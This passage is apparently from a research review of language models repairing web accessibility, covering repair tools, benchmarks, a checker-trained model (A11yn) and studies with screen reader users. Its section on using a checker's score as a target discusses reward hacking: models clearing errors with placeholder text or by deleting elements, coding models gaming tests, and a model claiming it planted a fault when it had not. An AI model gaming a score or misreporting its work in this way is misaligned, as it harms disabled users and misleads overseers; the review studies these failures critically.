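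Extra attempts rarely helped Kimi. It passed the tests on its first attempt for 67% of the pages, passed on its second for 2%, and failed all three attempts for the remaining 31%. A second attempt helped AccessGuru much more, perhaps because its feedback concerned one error in one snippet, while Kimi got general feedback about a whole page. Oyelayo and colleagues suspect that feedback naming the exact faulty element would have worked better.

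### Repairing an application's source code

Many modern sites are single-page applications, which load once and then use scripts to swap the content as people move around. Those scripts can undo a repair made in the browser, just as they can undo a repair made by an overlay, so a lasting repair should be made in the source files.

In *Automated LLM-Based Accessibility Remediation*, Fernández-Navarro and Chicano (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 12 public websites and six open-source projects built with Angular, Google's framework for web applications. Their tool sends the model each image that lacks a description, along with screenshots of the page at phone, tablet and desktop sizes. For the public websites, it patches the page in a browser and saves a corrected copy. For the Angular projects, it edits the source files, compiles the application, and discards any change that breaks the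 build or fails to fix the error.

The tool fixed an average of 80% of the detected errors per website and 86% of all detected errors across the Angular projects. If the website errors were also pooled, the figure would be 84%.

The tool left eight websites with no detected errors, five of them on the researchers' own university's domain. It struggled on four, all health sites, including a regional health service where it fixed 5 of 21 errors. Fernández-Navarro and Chicano blame outdated page structures and third-party widgets.

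All six Angular projects still compiled after the repairs. The researchers also compared each repaired site with the original by hand, and found small layout shifts on two websites but no broken navigation or disabled form fields in the Angular projects. This is evidence that a model can edit an application's source code without damaging it, and few other repair studies test for this.

Nobody tested the applications with assistive technology. When a single-page application swaps its content, a screen reader user may get lost unless the keyboard focus moves to the new content. Fernández-Navarro and Chicano describe this problem, but axe-core can't detect it by scanning one state of a page, so their 86% figure doesn't cover it.

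Their prompts may also weaken the model's repairs. The general prompt for websites tells GPT-4o to "Add aria-labels, alt text, or fix focusable elements". On the shop page, that wording would favor an `aria-label` on the quantity field over the proper `<label>` that the first rule of ARIA recommends.

### Comparing models with developers

An imperfect model might still produce fewer errors than the people who write most websites. Suh and Malek (2025), in *Human or LLM?*, tested this on ten active open-source web projects, including Bootstrap and the documentation site for Vue. One copy of a model summarized each block of the developers' code, and another copy, which never saw the original, wrote new code from the summary. The prompts didn't mention accessibility. IBM's accessibility checker and QualWeb then tested both versions. The table gives the share of testable elements in which each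 checker detected an error.

| Checker | Developers | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 42.5% | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| QualWeb | 12.5% | 10.5% | 11.3% |

Both models beat the developers on both checkers. Contrast accounted for 80% of the errors that IBM's checker found, and GPT-4o cut those nearly in half. It also reduced errors in alternative text by more than 70%. But both models made more ARIA errors than the developers did.

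The averages include some poor results. On IBM's checker, GPT-4o did better than the developers on six of the ten projects. Both models did worse on Bootstrap and on PostgreSQL's website, where the developers' code already had the lowest error rates. Roselli's test of an overlay on a fairly clean page showed a similar pattern.

GPT-4o's error rate on IBM's checker rose from 34.7% to 38.6% when the prompt told it to follow accessibility guidelines, and to 44.9% when the prompt also included examples of correct and faulty code. That last figure was higher than the rate for the developers' own code. Suh and Malek found that the models had added accessibility attributes that conflicted with the rest of the code. They got the lowest rates on IBM's checker by sending the model a report of specific errors to fix.

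These results apply more to writing new pages than to repairing old ones. A small business that asks a model for a new website may well get fewer detected errors than it would from an ordinary developer. It is less clear whether the site would be easier to use, because the models wrote from summaries without seeing the pages' images, and they did worse on ARIA, where mistakes can badly mislead screen reader users.

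### Fixing issues that real projects reported

Accessibility problems reported to software projects often involve several files. Tschoner's TU Wien thesis, *A11y-Bench* (2025), collects 51 such issues from three libraries of ready-made interface components: Elastic's EUI, IBM's Carbon and Grommet. The projects' developers had already fixed each issue and written tests that failed on the old code and passed on the new. A model had to find the relevant files and write a change that passed these tests.

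Three open-weight models from 2025 (Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) together resolved one of the 51 issues. In 54% of cases the tool produced no change. DeepSeek's model was the best at finding where to make changes, but it edited exactly the right set of files in only 15% of cases.

Part of the failure comes from the setup. Tschoner used a tool that chooses the files first and can't go back to look for others, and he thinks it suits these tasks poorly. On a general benchmark of JavaScript and TypeScript issues, the same method with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved between 9% and 12%. At that rate, it would have resolved four to six of the 51 tasks. Some of the tests also accept only output that exactly matches the developers' version, so they may have rejected repairs that would have worked for users.

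The result is therefore weak evidence about how well models understand accessibility. A coding agent that searches the project, runs the tests and revises its work would probably do better. The gap between 1 of 51 here and 204 of 250 for AccessGuru still shows how much results depend on the task. AccessGuru's models received the faulty element and the name of the rule it broke, while Tschoner's models had to work out which files to change from a written complaint.

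### Trying the code with a keyboard and a screen reader

In 2024, Iyad Abu Doush and Reem Kassem asked two chatbots to write web page features and tested the code by using it, according to Aljedaani and Mollik. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 27 pieces of code.

| Test | ChatGPT 3.5 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Code is valid | 96% | 89% |
| Code is correct | 78% | 63% |
| Code works with a screen reader | 56% | 48% |

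If the sample was 27, ChatGPT wrote 26 valid pieces, but only 15 of them worked with a screen reader. The review's entry for AccessGuru doesn't match the results in the AccessGuru paper, so the review's other second-hand figures deserve some caution.

In *Can generative AI create accessible web code?*, Abu Doush and Kassem (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o, Copilot Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 to write eleven web components, such as a login form, an accordion and a table with several headers. They stated the accessibility requirements in the prompt, then tested each component with a keyboard and a screen reader. According to Aljedaani and Mollik, Claude and Copilot had the best first attempts and got eight of the eleven right.

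When a component failed, the researchers described the problem to the model and asked for a correction, and the results improved significantly. AccessGuru uses the same repair procedure, but here the error report comes from a person who has used the component. For example, a tester who tried the wool shop could tell the model that the Tab key skips "Add to cart".

Experts have rated other model-written pages more favorably. Guriţă and Vatavu asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku to write home pages for banking apps, and rated the severity of the accessibility problems from 0 to 4. Aljedaani and Mollik report average ratings of 1.5 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.6 for Claude. The averages dropped to 0.4 and 0.2 when the prompt asked for accessibility, and to zero after each model had reviewed its own work. This contradicts Suh and Malek's finding that asking for accessibility doesn't help, but the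 two teams used different measures, and a model writing a home page from scratch has no existing code to conflict with.

### How many repairs disabled people have tried

Aljedaani and Mollik's tables list disabled participants for nine of their 33 studies, which date from November 2025 or earlier. Most of those nine tested something other than a repaired page, such as descriptions of videos or summaries of news articles. This is a rough count from the tables, since Aljedaani and Mollik don't report how many studies tested repairs with disabled people.

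Two studies had disabled people try pages that a model had repaired. In one, 17 blind people and 4 people with low vision tested shopping pages that GPT-4o had reorganized, and they finished their tasks faster than on the original pages. In the other, four people, two of them with low vision, tried university pages. In a related study, 15 blind and low-vision people tried news pages with automatically generated headings.

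The other studies relied on checkers, experts, students or the researchers themselves. Of the 33 studies, 21 deal with alternative text, 16 with contrast, 11 with keyboard use and only one with the order in which focus moves through a page. No disabled users tested the results of AccessGuru, the Kimi experiment, the Angular tool, A11y-Bench or the comparison with developers.

### The age of the models

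| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Fathallah and colleagues | GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder | 2023–2024 |
| Suh and Malek | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder | 2024 |
| Fernández-Navarro and Chicano | GPT-4o | 2024 |
| Abu Doush and Kassem | ChatGPT 4o, Copilot Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 | 2024–2025 |
| Tschoner | Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 2025 |
| Oyelayo and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | 2026 |

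Even Kimi K2.5, the newest of these models, was almost a year old by December 2026. Models have become much better at programming in that time, so a current model would probably fail less often than these studies report. Errors that involve a whole document or several files are the most likely to have become rarer, because newer models can handle much more code at once.

Using a better model doesn't make the second scan a better test, because turning "Add to cart" into a real button would not improve the axe-core results.

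## Using a checker's score as the target

In most of these repair programs, a checker's result decides when the model stops. Some researchers have gone further and trained a model on that result, so that it learns to write code in which the checker finds few errors. There is a short argument for expecting trouble from this:

1. A checker detects only some of the barriers on a page.
2. The cheapest change that clears a detected error often leaves the barrier in place.
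3. A system trained to raise the checker's score will find those cheap changes.

If all three statements are true, the score can go on rising after the pages have stopped getting easier to use.

### Goodhart's law

The argument is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, expressed the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy.

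In machine learning, the measure is often a reward, a score the training program receives for each output. Developers who can't compute what they want use a proxy, a substitute they can compute. Here the proxy is the number of errors axe-core reports, and the goal is a page that disabled people can use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but that training later pushes the model toward unusual outputs for which the proxy is a poor measure of quality.

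*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has three possible answers to a request. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

C has the highest reward, so training makes it more common, and a model that always answered C would have an average quality of 0.4. Before training, the average quality is 0.74, and the reward looks sound because A scores higher than B and C hardly ever appears. For a web page, C might be a page with so little on it that a checker finds nothing wrong.

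### How well the premises hold

There is direct evidence that checkers miss barriers, since axe-core missed nearly all the keyboard faults in Deque's own audits.

Some easy changes clear an error without removing the barrier, as the repairs to the wool shop's page showed. How often they are the easiest option depends on the rule. WCAG defines contrast as a number, so the usual way to clear a contrast error is to change the colors, which makes the text easier to read. Rules about names and descriptions mostly require only that some text be present, and `alt="image"` is quicker to write than a description of a scarf. Deleting the faulty element clears almost any error.

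Some people and some models do take these shortcuts. *Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (2025), a study of multilingual websites, found that much of their accessibility text was very short, often a single generic word, "possibly to satisfy automated checks", though this is a guess about the developers' motives. Fathallah and colleagues saw models delete faulty elements under the older prompting methods they tested. But there seem to be no counts of how often the easiest fix is the wrong one, so the argument's claim that this happens often is an inference. Contrast errors make up about 60% of the errors in WebAIM's 2026 survey, so a tempting shortcut may exist for only a minority of errors.

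Research in other fields strongly supports the claim that models will learn the shortcuts in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the reward rose from -0.5 to 1.7, while a second measure, of what the researchers wanted, stayed near zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes 2023 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who found that training a model hard against an imperfect reward could eventually lower its performance on a better measure.

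The tendency is not universal, however. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight coding models twenty tasks, three times each, and looked for attempts to game the tests. At least one model made an apparent attempt on all but two of the tasks, but the number and kind of attempts varied widely between models. The paper also concluded that recent Claude models no longer showed the behavior people had reported in earlier ones.

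### Training a model on axe-core

Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *A11YN*, trained a model on a checker's results. They started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight coding model, and had GPT-4o-mini write 6,800 requests for web pages in 68 categories. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned a high one. For each request, the training works like this:

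1. The model writes six versions of the page.
2. Axe-core loads each version in a browser and lists its errors.
3. A program turns each list into a reward.
4. The program subtracts the average reward of the six versions from each one's reward and divides by their standard deviation.
5. An update makes the above-average versions more likely and the below-average ones less likely. A small penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the original.

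The reward starts at 2 and drops for every element with an error, by an amount that depends on axe-core's severity rating:

```
reward = 2 - (0.1 × minor + 0.2 × moderate + 0.3 × serious + 0.4 × critical)
```

If the result is negative, the reward is 0. A page with one critical, two serious and three moderate errors loses 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.6 and scores 0.4. A page with five critical errors scores 0, and so does a page with ten, so the model gets no credit for halving the errors on a very bad page. If all six versions score 0, the training program cannot rank them.

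On the wool shop's page, the photo without a description is a critical error, so clearing it adds 0.4 to the reward. The model gets the same gain whether it describes the photo as "Dark green wool scarf in a herringbone weave" or just "image", writes an empty `alt`, or leaves the photo out.

Suppose two of the six versions differ only in that text, with "image" in one and a good description in the other. Axe-core gives them the same score, so the update reinforces both equally. The danger is milder than in the legal example, where the wrong thing earned a higher reward. Which one the model ends up writing depends mostly on its habits before training, so the most likely harm is that descriptions stay as poor as they were while the score improves.

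The reward favors leaving things out, because every photo, field or button is another place where an error can lower the reward, and no element can raise it. The reward also doesn't cover what happens when someone uses the page. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training requests under instructions not to consider interactivity.

### What the trained model did

Yoon and colleagues tested the trained model, which they call A11yn, on 300 new requests based on real web pages. They counted the errors axe-core found, weighted them from 1 for minor to 4 for critical, and divided the weighted total by the number of elements on the pages to get a rate. The table includes the original model prompted with FeedA11y, Suh and Malek's method of reporting a model's errors back to it. The last column gives approximate page sizes, calculated by dividing the total by the rate.

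| Model | Weighted errors | Weighted errors per element | Elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 5,392 | 0.38 | 47 |
| The same, with FeedA11y | 3,576 | 0.21 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8,588 | 0.27 | 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12,210 | 0.29 | 140 |
| A11yn | 1,918 | 0.15 | 43 |

Training cut the weighted errors by 64% and the rate per element by 60%. (The paper's own counts for each severity add up to 2,001 for A11yn, not 1,918, which would make the first figure 63%.)

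Part of this is very probably a real improvement. Contrast errors fell from 702 to 418, and a person with low vision can read the corrected text more easily. Links without text fell from 129 to 47.

The largest drop was in errors involving landmarks, the regions such as `<nav>` and `<main>` that let screen reader users jump around a page. Errors for content outside a landmark fell from 894 to 143, and errors for a missing main landmark fell from 164 to 17. These two rules, neither of which is a WCAG requirement, account for nearly two thirds of the errors that disappeared.

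Landmarks help, but a model could satisfy both rules by wrapping the whole page in one `<main>`. On the shop page, that would put the thirty menu links inside the main landmark, so a blind shopper who jumped to the main content would land at the top of the menu. The paper doesn't describe how A11yn arranged its landmarks.

The test can't detect problems of this kind because it repeats the training measure. Its weights of 1 to 4 are ten times the training weights, so the test score is ten times the penalty the model learned to reduce, without the floor at zero. The results show that the model learned the task and could apply it to new requests. Yoon and colleagues go further, writing that the drop in link errors suggests that A11yn "reliably assigns accessible and descriptive link texts". But axe-core's rule requires only that a link have text, so "click here" passes.

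No disabled people tried the pages, and the paper reports no tests with assistive technology and no ratings of the descriptions. GPT-4.1 graded screenshots for appearance and relevance, and gave both the original model and A11yn an average of 3.6 out of 5. That score and the page sizes suggest that training did not make the model remove most of the content from its pages. But GPT-4.1 had instructions not to penalize missing images, so a model that had learned to leave out photos would have lost few points.

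The paper doesn't report checking for gaming, so its results neither support nor refute the claim that a model trained on a checker's score will find easy ways to raise it without helping disabled users. Someone could test part of that claim by comparing the model's descriptions and link texts from before and after training.

### Errors per element

Raw error counts penalize models that write longer pages, so Yoon and colleagues also reported an error rate per element. But adding error-free elements lowers this rate without removing any barriers. For example, a page with 30 weighted errors and 100 elements has a rate of 0.30, and adding 100 empty `<div>` elements lowers it to 0.15.

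The effect appears in the table even though no one was trying to cause it. Claude Sonnet 4's pages had about 41 weighted errors each, compared with 18 for the untrained Qwen model's, but their error rate was lower because they had about three times as many elements. Neither the error count nor the rate shows whether Claude's pages were harder to use, which depends on what the extra elements contained and where the errors were.

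Suh and Malek's original rate divides the number of faulty elements by the number of elements that could have had an error, which should leave out most empty containers. Yoon and colleagues divided by all elements instead, so their rate is easier to improve just by adding empty containers. Even the original rate improves if a developer adds twenty correctly labeled links to the footer.

A11yn's training reward used the error total, so the model had no incentive to pad its pages. However, deleting content can lower the total. Neither an error total nor an error rate gives special weight to an error on the one button a shopper needs.

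### Feedback from one checker, scores from another

FeedA11y makes a checker's rules the target without training the model. One model writes the code without accessibility instructions. A second model then reports the errors, using the checker's rules, each element's colors and other styles, and tests drawn from WCAG. The first model reasons about each reported error, changes only the affected code and reviews the result. The cycle runs up to three times, averaging 2.4.

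When the feedback came from QualWeb's rules, Suh and Malek scored the result with IBM's checker, and vice versa. Code that merely satisfied the quirks of one set of rules would therefore be less likely to score well. Yoon and colleagues did not take this precaution.

| Share of testable elements with errors | GPT-4o, plain prompt | GPT-4o, FeedA11y | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, plain prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, FeedA11y |
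|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's checker | 34.7% | 29.2% | 34.8% | 30.0% |
| QualWeb | 10.5% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 10.7% |

Results improved in three of the four comparisons, though only slightly in one. GPT-4o got a little worse on QualWeb, where it added errors involving link titles and lists of links. About two thirds of its average gain on IBM's checker across ten projects came from Django's website, which went from 77.1% to 39.9%.

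Researchers who train coding models use a similar safeguard. *Countdown-Code* (2026) showed models up to three tests for each programming problem and hid the rest, so that an answer fitted to the visible tests would fail the others. The researchers warn that failing a hidden test does not prove gaming, since the model may have made a mistake. A second checker is a weaker safeguard than a hidden test, because checkers share many blind spots. Neither IBM's rules nor QualWeb's can detect whether a fluent description matches the photo. Suh and Malek acknowledge that their rate does not fully reflect real users' experience.

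*WebAccessVL* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used IBM's accessibility checker at every stage. An annotator corrected 1,500 web pages by hand, spending seven to ten minutes on each and using the checker to reduce the errors. The researchers trained models on 500 of the corrected pages. To repair a page, the model receives its code, a screenshot and the checker's report, along with a statement that the output should have zero violations. The checker then scans the result, and any remaining violations go back to the model. On the other 1,000 pages, the same checker found 0.211 errors per page after repair, down from 5.34, while GPT-5's repairs left 1.68.

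This model learned by imitating a person's corrections, so it may have learned good practices that don't raise any checker's score. Zheng and colleagues also compared each description with its picture, which an error count doesn't do. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. CLIP should give "blue mug" a low score for a photo of a scarf, but its score doesn't measure whether a description suits the page it is on.

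### Refusing changes that don't reduce errors

A checker can also block harmful changes. Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, built a browser extension that asks a language model on the visitor's computer to improve a page's styling. They first ran it without a checker to block changes, on ten sites with obvious faults and ten with a reputation for accessibility. One person scored every page before and after on 18 measures, such as contrast, line height and visible focus outlines.

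Five small models produced usable code. In their 100 trials, 24 pages improved, 20 got worse and 56 had no net change. On the accessible sites, there were 14 improvements and 14 regressions. The models did best with font size and line height, which a single rule can change across a page. They often broke contrast, because they received the styling rules as text, which didn't show which color ended up on which background.

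Wanscher and colleagues then added a gatekeeper, which works in a loop:

1. Seven automated checks, two of them from axe-core, test the page in the browser.
2. The model proposes new styling, and the program applies it.
3. The checks run again.
4. The program keeps the change only if the total number of errors has fallen and no new type of error has appeared. Otherwise it removes the styling, which restores the page exactly, and tries again, up to three times.

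They tested the loop on 42 pages, 30 of them with planted faults, using simple programs with known behavior in place of a language model. One program always proposed harmful styling, and the loop rejected all 126 attempts. Another always proposed the right fix, and the loop repaired all 30 faulty pages. They had not yet run the loop with the five models, so nobody knows how many of the 24 improvements it would have kept or how many of the 20 regressions it would have caught.

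The guarantee covers only the total number of errors on those seven checks, so individual elements can still get worse. Suppose the shop page has three paragraphs with cramped lines and one pale line of text in the footer. New styling fixes the paragraphs but makes the words "Add to cart" pale too. The total falls from four errors to two, and low contrast was already on the list, so the loop accepts the change. A shopper with low vision can now read the paragraphs comfortably but may not be able to find the button.

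The loop also rejects useful changes that the checks don't measure. It rejected every edit to a clean page, which is sensible for styling that already works. Wanscher and colleagues want to extend the approach to HTML and ARIA. With the same rule and axe-core as the checker, the loop would accept `alt="image"` on the shop's photo because that removes an error, but it would then reject replacing "image" with a real description. It would also reject turning the "Add to cart" `<div>` into a button, since axe-core reports no error there.

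### Adding more to the score

Raising a site's accessibility score can make the site worse in ways the score doesn't measure. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* repeated 24 of its tests after giving the coding agents a Skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. A general accessibility Skill raised the average accessibility score from 88.06 to 92.13, and the agents began running accessibility checks, which none had done before. But the score for whether the sites worked as requested fell by 19 points. A second Skill, for color contrast, cut the share of elements with contrast errors from 12.5% to 4%. Neither Skill made any site fully accessible.

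Some researchers therefore build rewards from several parts. *WebUIProof* (2026), which trains models to write web interfaces, adds up a grade for appearance, the success rate of a program that clicks links and fills in forms, and a bonus for more substantial code. The bonus is meant to discourage very minimal pages that look fine but do not work.

The reward could also include a language model's judgment of whether a description fits its picture, but such judges make mistakes too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a language model judged whether newly written tests would catch known wrong solutions to programming problems. When the researchers ran the tests, 30 of the 61 approvals they could check were wrong.

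*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a model to write small interfaces for tasks such as booking flights. The first reward used a language-model judge, which could give high scores to plausible interfaces whose controls didn't submit the right values. The researchers compared the judge's scores with what happened when a simulated user tried the interfaces, and rewrote the reward twice. In the final version, an interface with a nearly empty accessibility tree scores at most 0.15 out of 1, which removes most of the benefit of deleting elements. Poorly labeled controls can cut the quality part of the reward by up to half.

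One of those labeling checks penalizes any label longer than five words or 39 characters. It would penalize "Remove dark green wool scarf from cart", although a blind shopper with five items in the cart might prefer that label to five buttons all labeled "Remove".

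## Repairs judged by tasks instead of rules

A shopper on the wool shop's page wants to find out what the scarf looks like, choose a quantity and buy it. Some researchers have tried measures closer to that task than a count of rule violations. They have had language models assess whether labels make sense, programs move through a page by keyboard, and disabled people try the page themselves.

### Language models as judges

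Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026), in *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, tested how well language models detect names and descriptions that are present but useless. They had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o write 300 web pages, then made 721 copies with one planted fault in each, such as an image described as "image" or a link that reads "Click here". The same three models then read the HTML of each copy, with a prompt that defined six types of fault, and reported any faults they found.

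| Planted fault | Claude found | Gemini found | GPT-4o found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless image description | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Vague link text | 92% | 94% | 81% |
| Vague button label | 82% | 92% | 82% |
| Heading that doesn't fit its section | 83% | 78% | 51% |
| Wrong or generic ARIA label | 72% | 94% | 88% |
| Generic form label | 83% | 92% | 82% |
| All types | 84% | 92% | 80% |

Axe-core would accept nearly all of these. Headings were the hardest type because the judge has to compare each heading with the content below it.

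These percentages account for missed faults but not false alarms, so a judge that objected to every element on every page would score 100%. This makes it hard to interpret the 541 faults that the judges reported in the 300 pages as first written, because nobody knows how many were real. The paper's counts for each fault type also add up to 1,086, about twice that total.

Calò and colleagues also asked four researchers with accessibility training to mark 324 elements on nine pages as adequate or faulty. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The experts' average was about 0.24, and some pairs hardly agreed at all. They disagreed, for example, about whether "Submit" is a clear enough label on a page with only one form.

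The models agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, but they matched the planted answers far better (0.69 to 0.94) than the experts did (0.23). One explanation is that a planted "Submit" label counts as a fault by definition, while an expert who looks at the page may find it clear. If so, the high detection rates partly measure how well the models apply the definitions in their prompt. The rates don't show whether any of these faults would have troubled a blind visitor, and Calò and colleagues want users of assistive technology to do the marking next time.

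### Using the judge as a reward

Calò and colleagues suggest that such judges could provide an additional reward when developers train models to write pages. Unlike the axe-core reward for A11yn, a judge would at least score "image" below a real description.

It would also give the model another score to exploit. Suppose a model being trained writes one of three descriptions for the photo of the dark green scarf:

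| Description | Accurate? | Axe-core | Judge that reads only the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "image" | Tells the shopper nothing | Passes | Probably objects |
| "Scarf" | Yes, but vague | Passes | May object |
| "Red wool scarf with a cable-knit pattern" | No | Passes | Probably accepts |

The judge would probably reward the false description more than the vague true one. Training could then teach the model to invent details, and a blind shopper could order the wrong scarf.

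Showing the judge the photo would help with this case, but other problems would remain. A judge that prefers labels with more context could push the model to rename "Add to cart" as "Buy wool scarf", which breaks the command that Niko, the voice control user, would speak. The model would also keep making errors that the judge misses. GPT-4o missed half the mismatched headings, so training a model on its scores would do little to improve the model's headings.

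Some of these weaknesses are easier to control in a judge trained for the job. Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on about 10,000 generated pages with planted faults. They rewarded it with the F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed faults. Across 19 design principles, five of them about accessibility, its F1 score rose from 36% to 84%. One of the five covers a clickable `<div>` styled as a button, the wool shop's worst fault, which axe-core doesn't report.

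When Mehta and colleagues asked a larger model to add a fault to a page, it often inserted a comment with no effect or made a change too slight to notice, and still reported success. They therefore displayed each altered page again and kept the fault only if the larger model could confirm it was there. This means the answers the small model learned from depend on the larger model's judgment. They propose using the small model as a reward for training code-writing models, but they left out keyboard navigation and focus because a single static page can't show them.

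### Moving through a page by keyboard

Ge and colleagues' checker, A11yLTLNav, covers part of that gap by pressing random keys and testing how the page responds. Its rules come from 56 earlier studies of the problems that blind, low-vision and keyboard-only users met on websites. Ge and colleagues sorted those problems by whether detecting them requires examining a single element, an action and its result, or a whole task. They then wrote rules for the second group.

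The rule about dialogs looks like this in Linear Temporal Logic:

```
G( openModal(d) → X focusInside(d) )
```

`G` means "at every point", `X` means "in the next state" and `d` is the dialog. A companion rule covers closing:

```
G( escapeClosesModal(d, v) → X( focus = v ) )
```

Here `v` is the button that opened the dialog, and focus has to return to it when someone presses Escape. The checker has to have stored `v` several key presses earlier.

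The program chooses only among keys that make sense at that point, such as Enter on a button or an arrow key in a date picker. Before and after each press, it records which element has focus, the elements' names, roles and states, and any text the page marks for announcement.

In one failure it found, pressing Enter on a button that lowers an item's quantity changed the quantity from two to one but moved focus back to the top of the document. On the wool shop's page, a keyboard user would have to press Tab thirty times to get back. Axe-core could scan the page before and after the key press without finding a problem.

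| Checker | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| WAVE | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Language-model agent | 276 | 158 | 57% |
| A11yLTLNav | 309 | 274 | 89% |

The totals exaggerate A11yLTLNav's advantage over axe-core and WAVE because those two checkers scanned only the first page of each site. Ge and colleagues also discarded any of the checkers' findings that didn't concern blind or low-vision users.

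The agent tried to complete tasks on each site and read what a screen reader would speak, but 59% of its attempts ran out of steps. Some of its false alarms came from stopping too early. In one, it reported that a ticket listing had no price, but a user would have heard the price a few key presses later.

Two researchers confirmed the reports by comparing them with recordings of the key presses, and settled disagreements by discussion. No disabled people took part. The 31 test sites were AI-written copies of real ones, because live sites often block automated visitors and change over time.

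Ge and colleagues ran the checker three times, for half an hour per site each time. The runs found 274, 269 and 257 confirmed failures, with 424 different ones in total. The first run therefore missed at least 150 failures, or 35% of those now known, so an empty report after one run is weak evidence that a site has no such failures.

A repair tool could also satisfy these rules without helping anyone. One rule requires accessible feedback after a key press changes the page, but A11yLTLNav doesn't check what a screen reader speaks, so a script that announced "Updated" after every key press would probably pass. The random key presses also can't reach the shop's original "Add to cart" `<div>` because Tab skips it, so a rule that starts with a key press on that control would never apply.

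Ge and colleagues suggest connecting the checker to a coding agent. After a failure, the checker would report which key caused it and what should have happened, then test the agent's repair. They haven't tried this yet.

### Rewriting shopping pages for screen reader users

*From Cluttered to Clear* (Yu, Ryskeldiev and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that AI changes can help. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* is an earlier version of the same study, so the two papers count as one test.

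Yu and colleagues first interviewed six screen reader users about shopping sites. Five complained of too many headings, such as long lists of product categories they had to skip one by one. Some described pages where the product's name was not a heading, or where the reviews came before it.

They then built a browser extension that sends a page's HTML to GPT-4o in pieces and puts the result back into the page. In one mode, the model corrects only tags and labels and leaves the layout alone. In the other, it rewrites the page as text, moves the sections into a sensible reading order and adds headings such as "Purchase Options". The extension scores how similar the new text is in meaning to the old, and rejects any version that scores below 90%.

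Fifteen other people tested the extension over Zoom, 11 of them completely blind. Each tried the original site of Mercari, a secondhand marketplace, and both altered versions, in varying order. They explored the home page, searched for a blender and read about one they liked. Yu and colleagues timed only how long people took to find the product description, because people browsed the other pages too freely for their times to be compared. The median times in the table come from *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026), a later account by one of the researchers.

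| Measure | Original | Tags corrected | Page rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to find the description | about 130 seconds | – | about 25 seconds |
| Overall experience, out of 5 | 3.14 | 4.57 | 5.0 |
| Help from headings, out of 5 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| People who liked it best | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Lighthouse violations on the product page | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The remaining participant liked the two altered versions equally.

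All 15 people were fastest on the rewritten page and slowest on the original. This follows from the study's test statistic for the times, which is 30, the highest possible value for 15 people and three versions.

The ratings are less reliable. Fifteen whole-number ratings can't average 4.57, but seven can. The earlier version's introduction mentions seven testers, so the averages may come from an earlier round of testing.

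The comparison between the two altered versions, both produced by the same model, bears most directly on whether repairs should aim at tasks. Correcting the tags helped, and rewriting the page in the order a listener needs helped more. Checker results barely differed, with Lighthouse finding one violation on each version of the search results page. But nobody has yet given disabled people the same page repaired once from a checker's error list and once with a task in mind.

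### What the rewriting lost

The test ended when people had read about the blender, so it didn't check whether they could put it in the cart or buy it. GPT-4o had been instructed to remove scripts as well as pictures, which could have broken those steps. Yu and colleagues write that buttons and forms kept working, but the paper doesn't count errors.

Ryskeldiev reports that the model once dropped an extended warranty link from an Amazon product page, so the researchers had the program put missing product links back. A screen reader user could not have known that the link had existed, and a 90% similarity threshold allows many such losses on a long page.

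Speed is a bigger obstacle to everyday use. Rewriting a page took one to five minutes and cost between $0.50 and $2.20. The measured times can't include that wait, since the median on the rewritten page was about 25 seconds. A shopper would wait at least a minute to save less than two minutes. Ryskeldiev calls such a delay a regression for anyone browsing quickly. Faster models and stored copies of rewritten pages would help, and a site's owner could spare visitors the wait by rewriting the page once and publishing the result.

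Some participants asked how to return to the original page and how to tell what had changed. Ryskeldiev also recalls that people preferred the rewritten version only after the researchers told them a model had produced it. If so, they may have been being polite. According to the original paper, however, people ranked the versions before the researchers explained them.

### Hiding what a task doesn't need

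*Task Mode* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Sechayk and Pavel, 2025) presents a browser extension that asks what the user wants to do, has GPT-4o score each element's relevance to that goal, and hides elements that score below a cutoff. Users can change the goal or the cutoff at any time.

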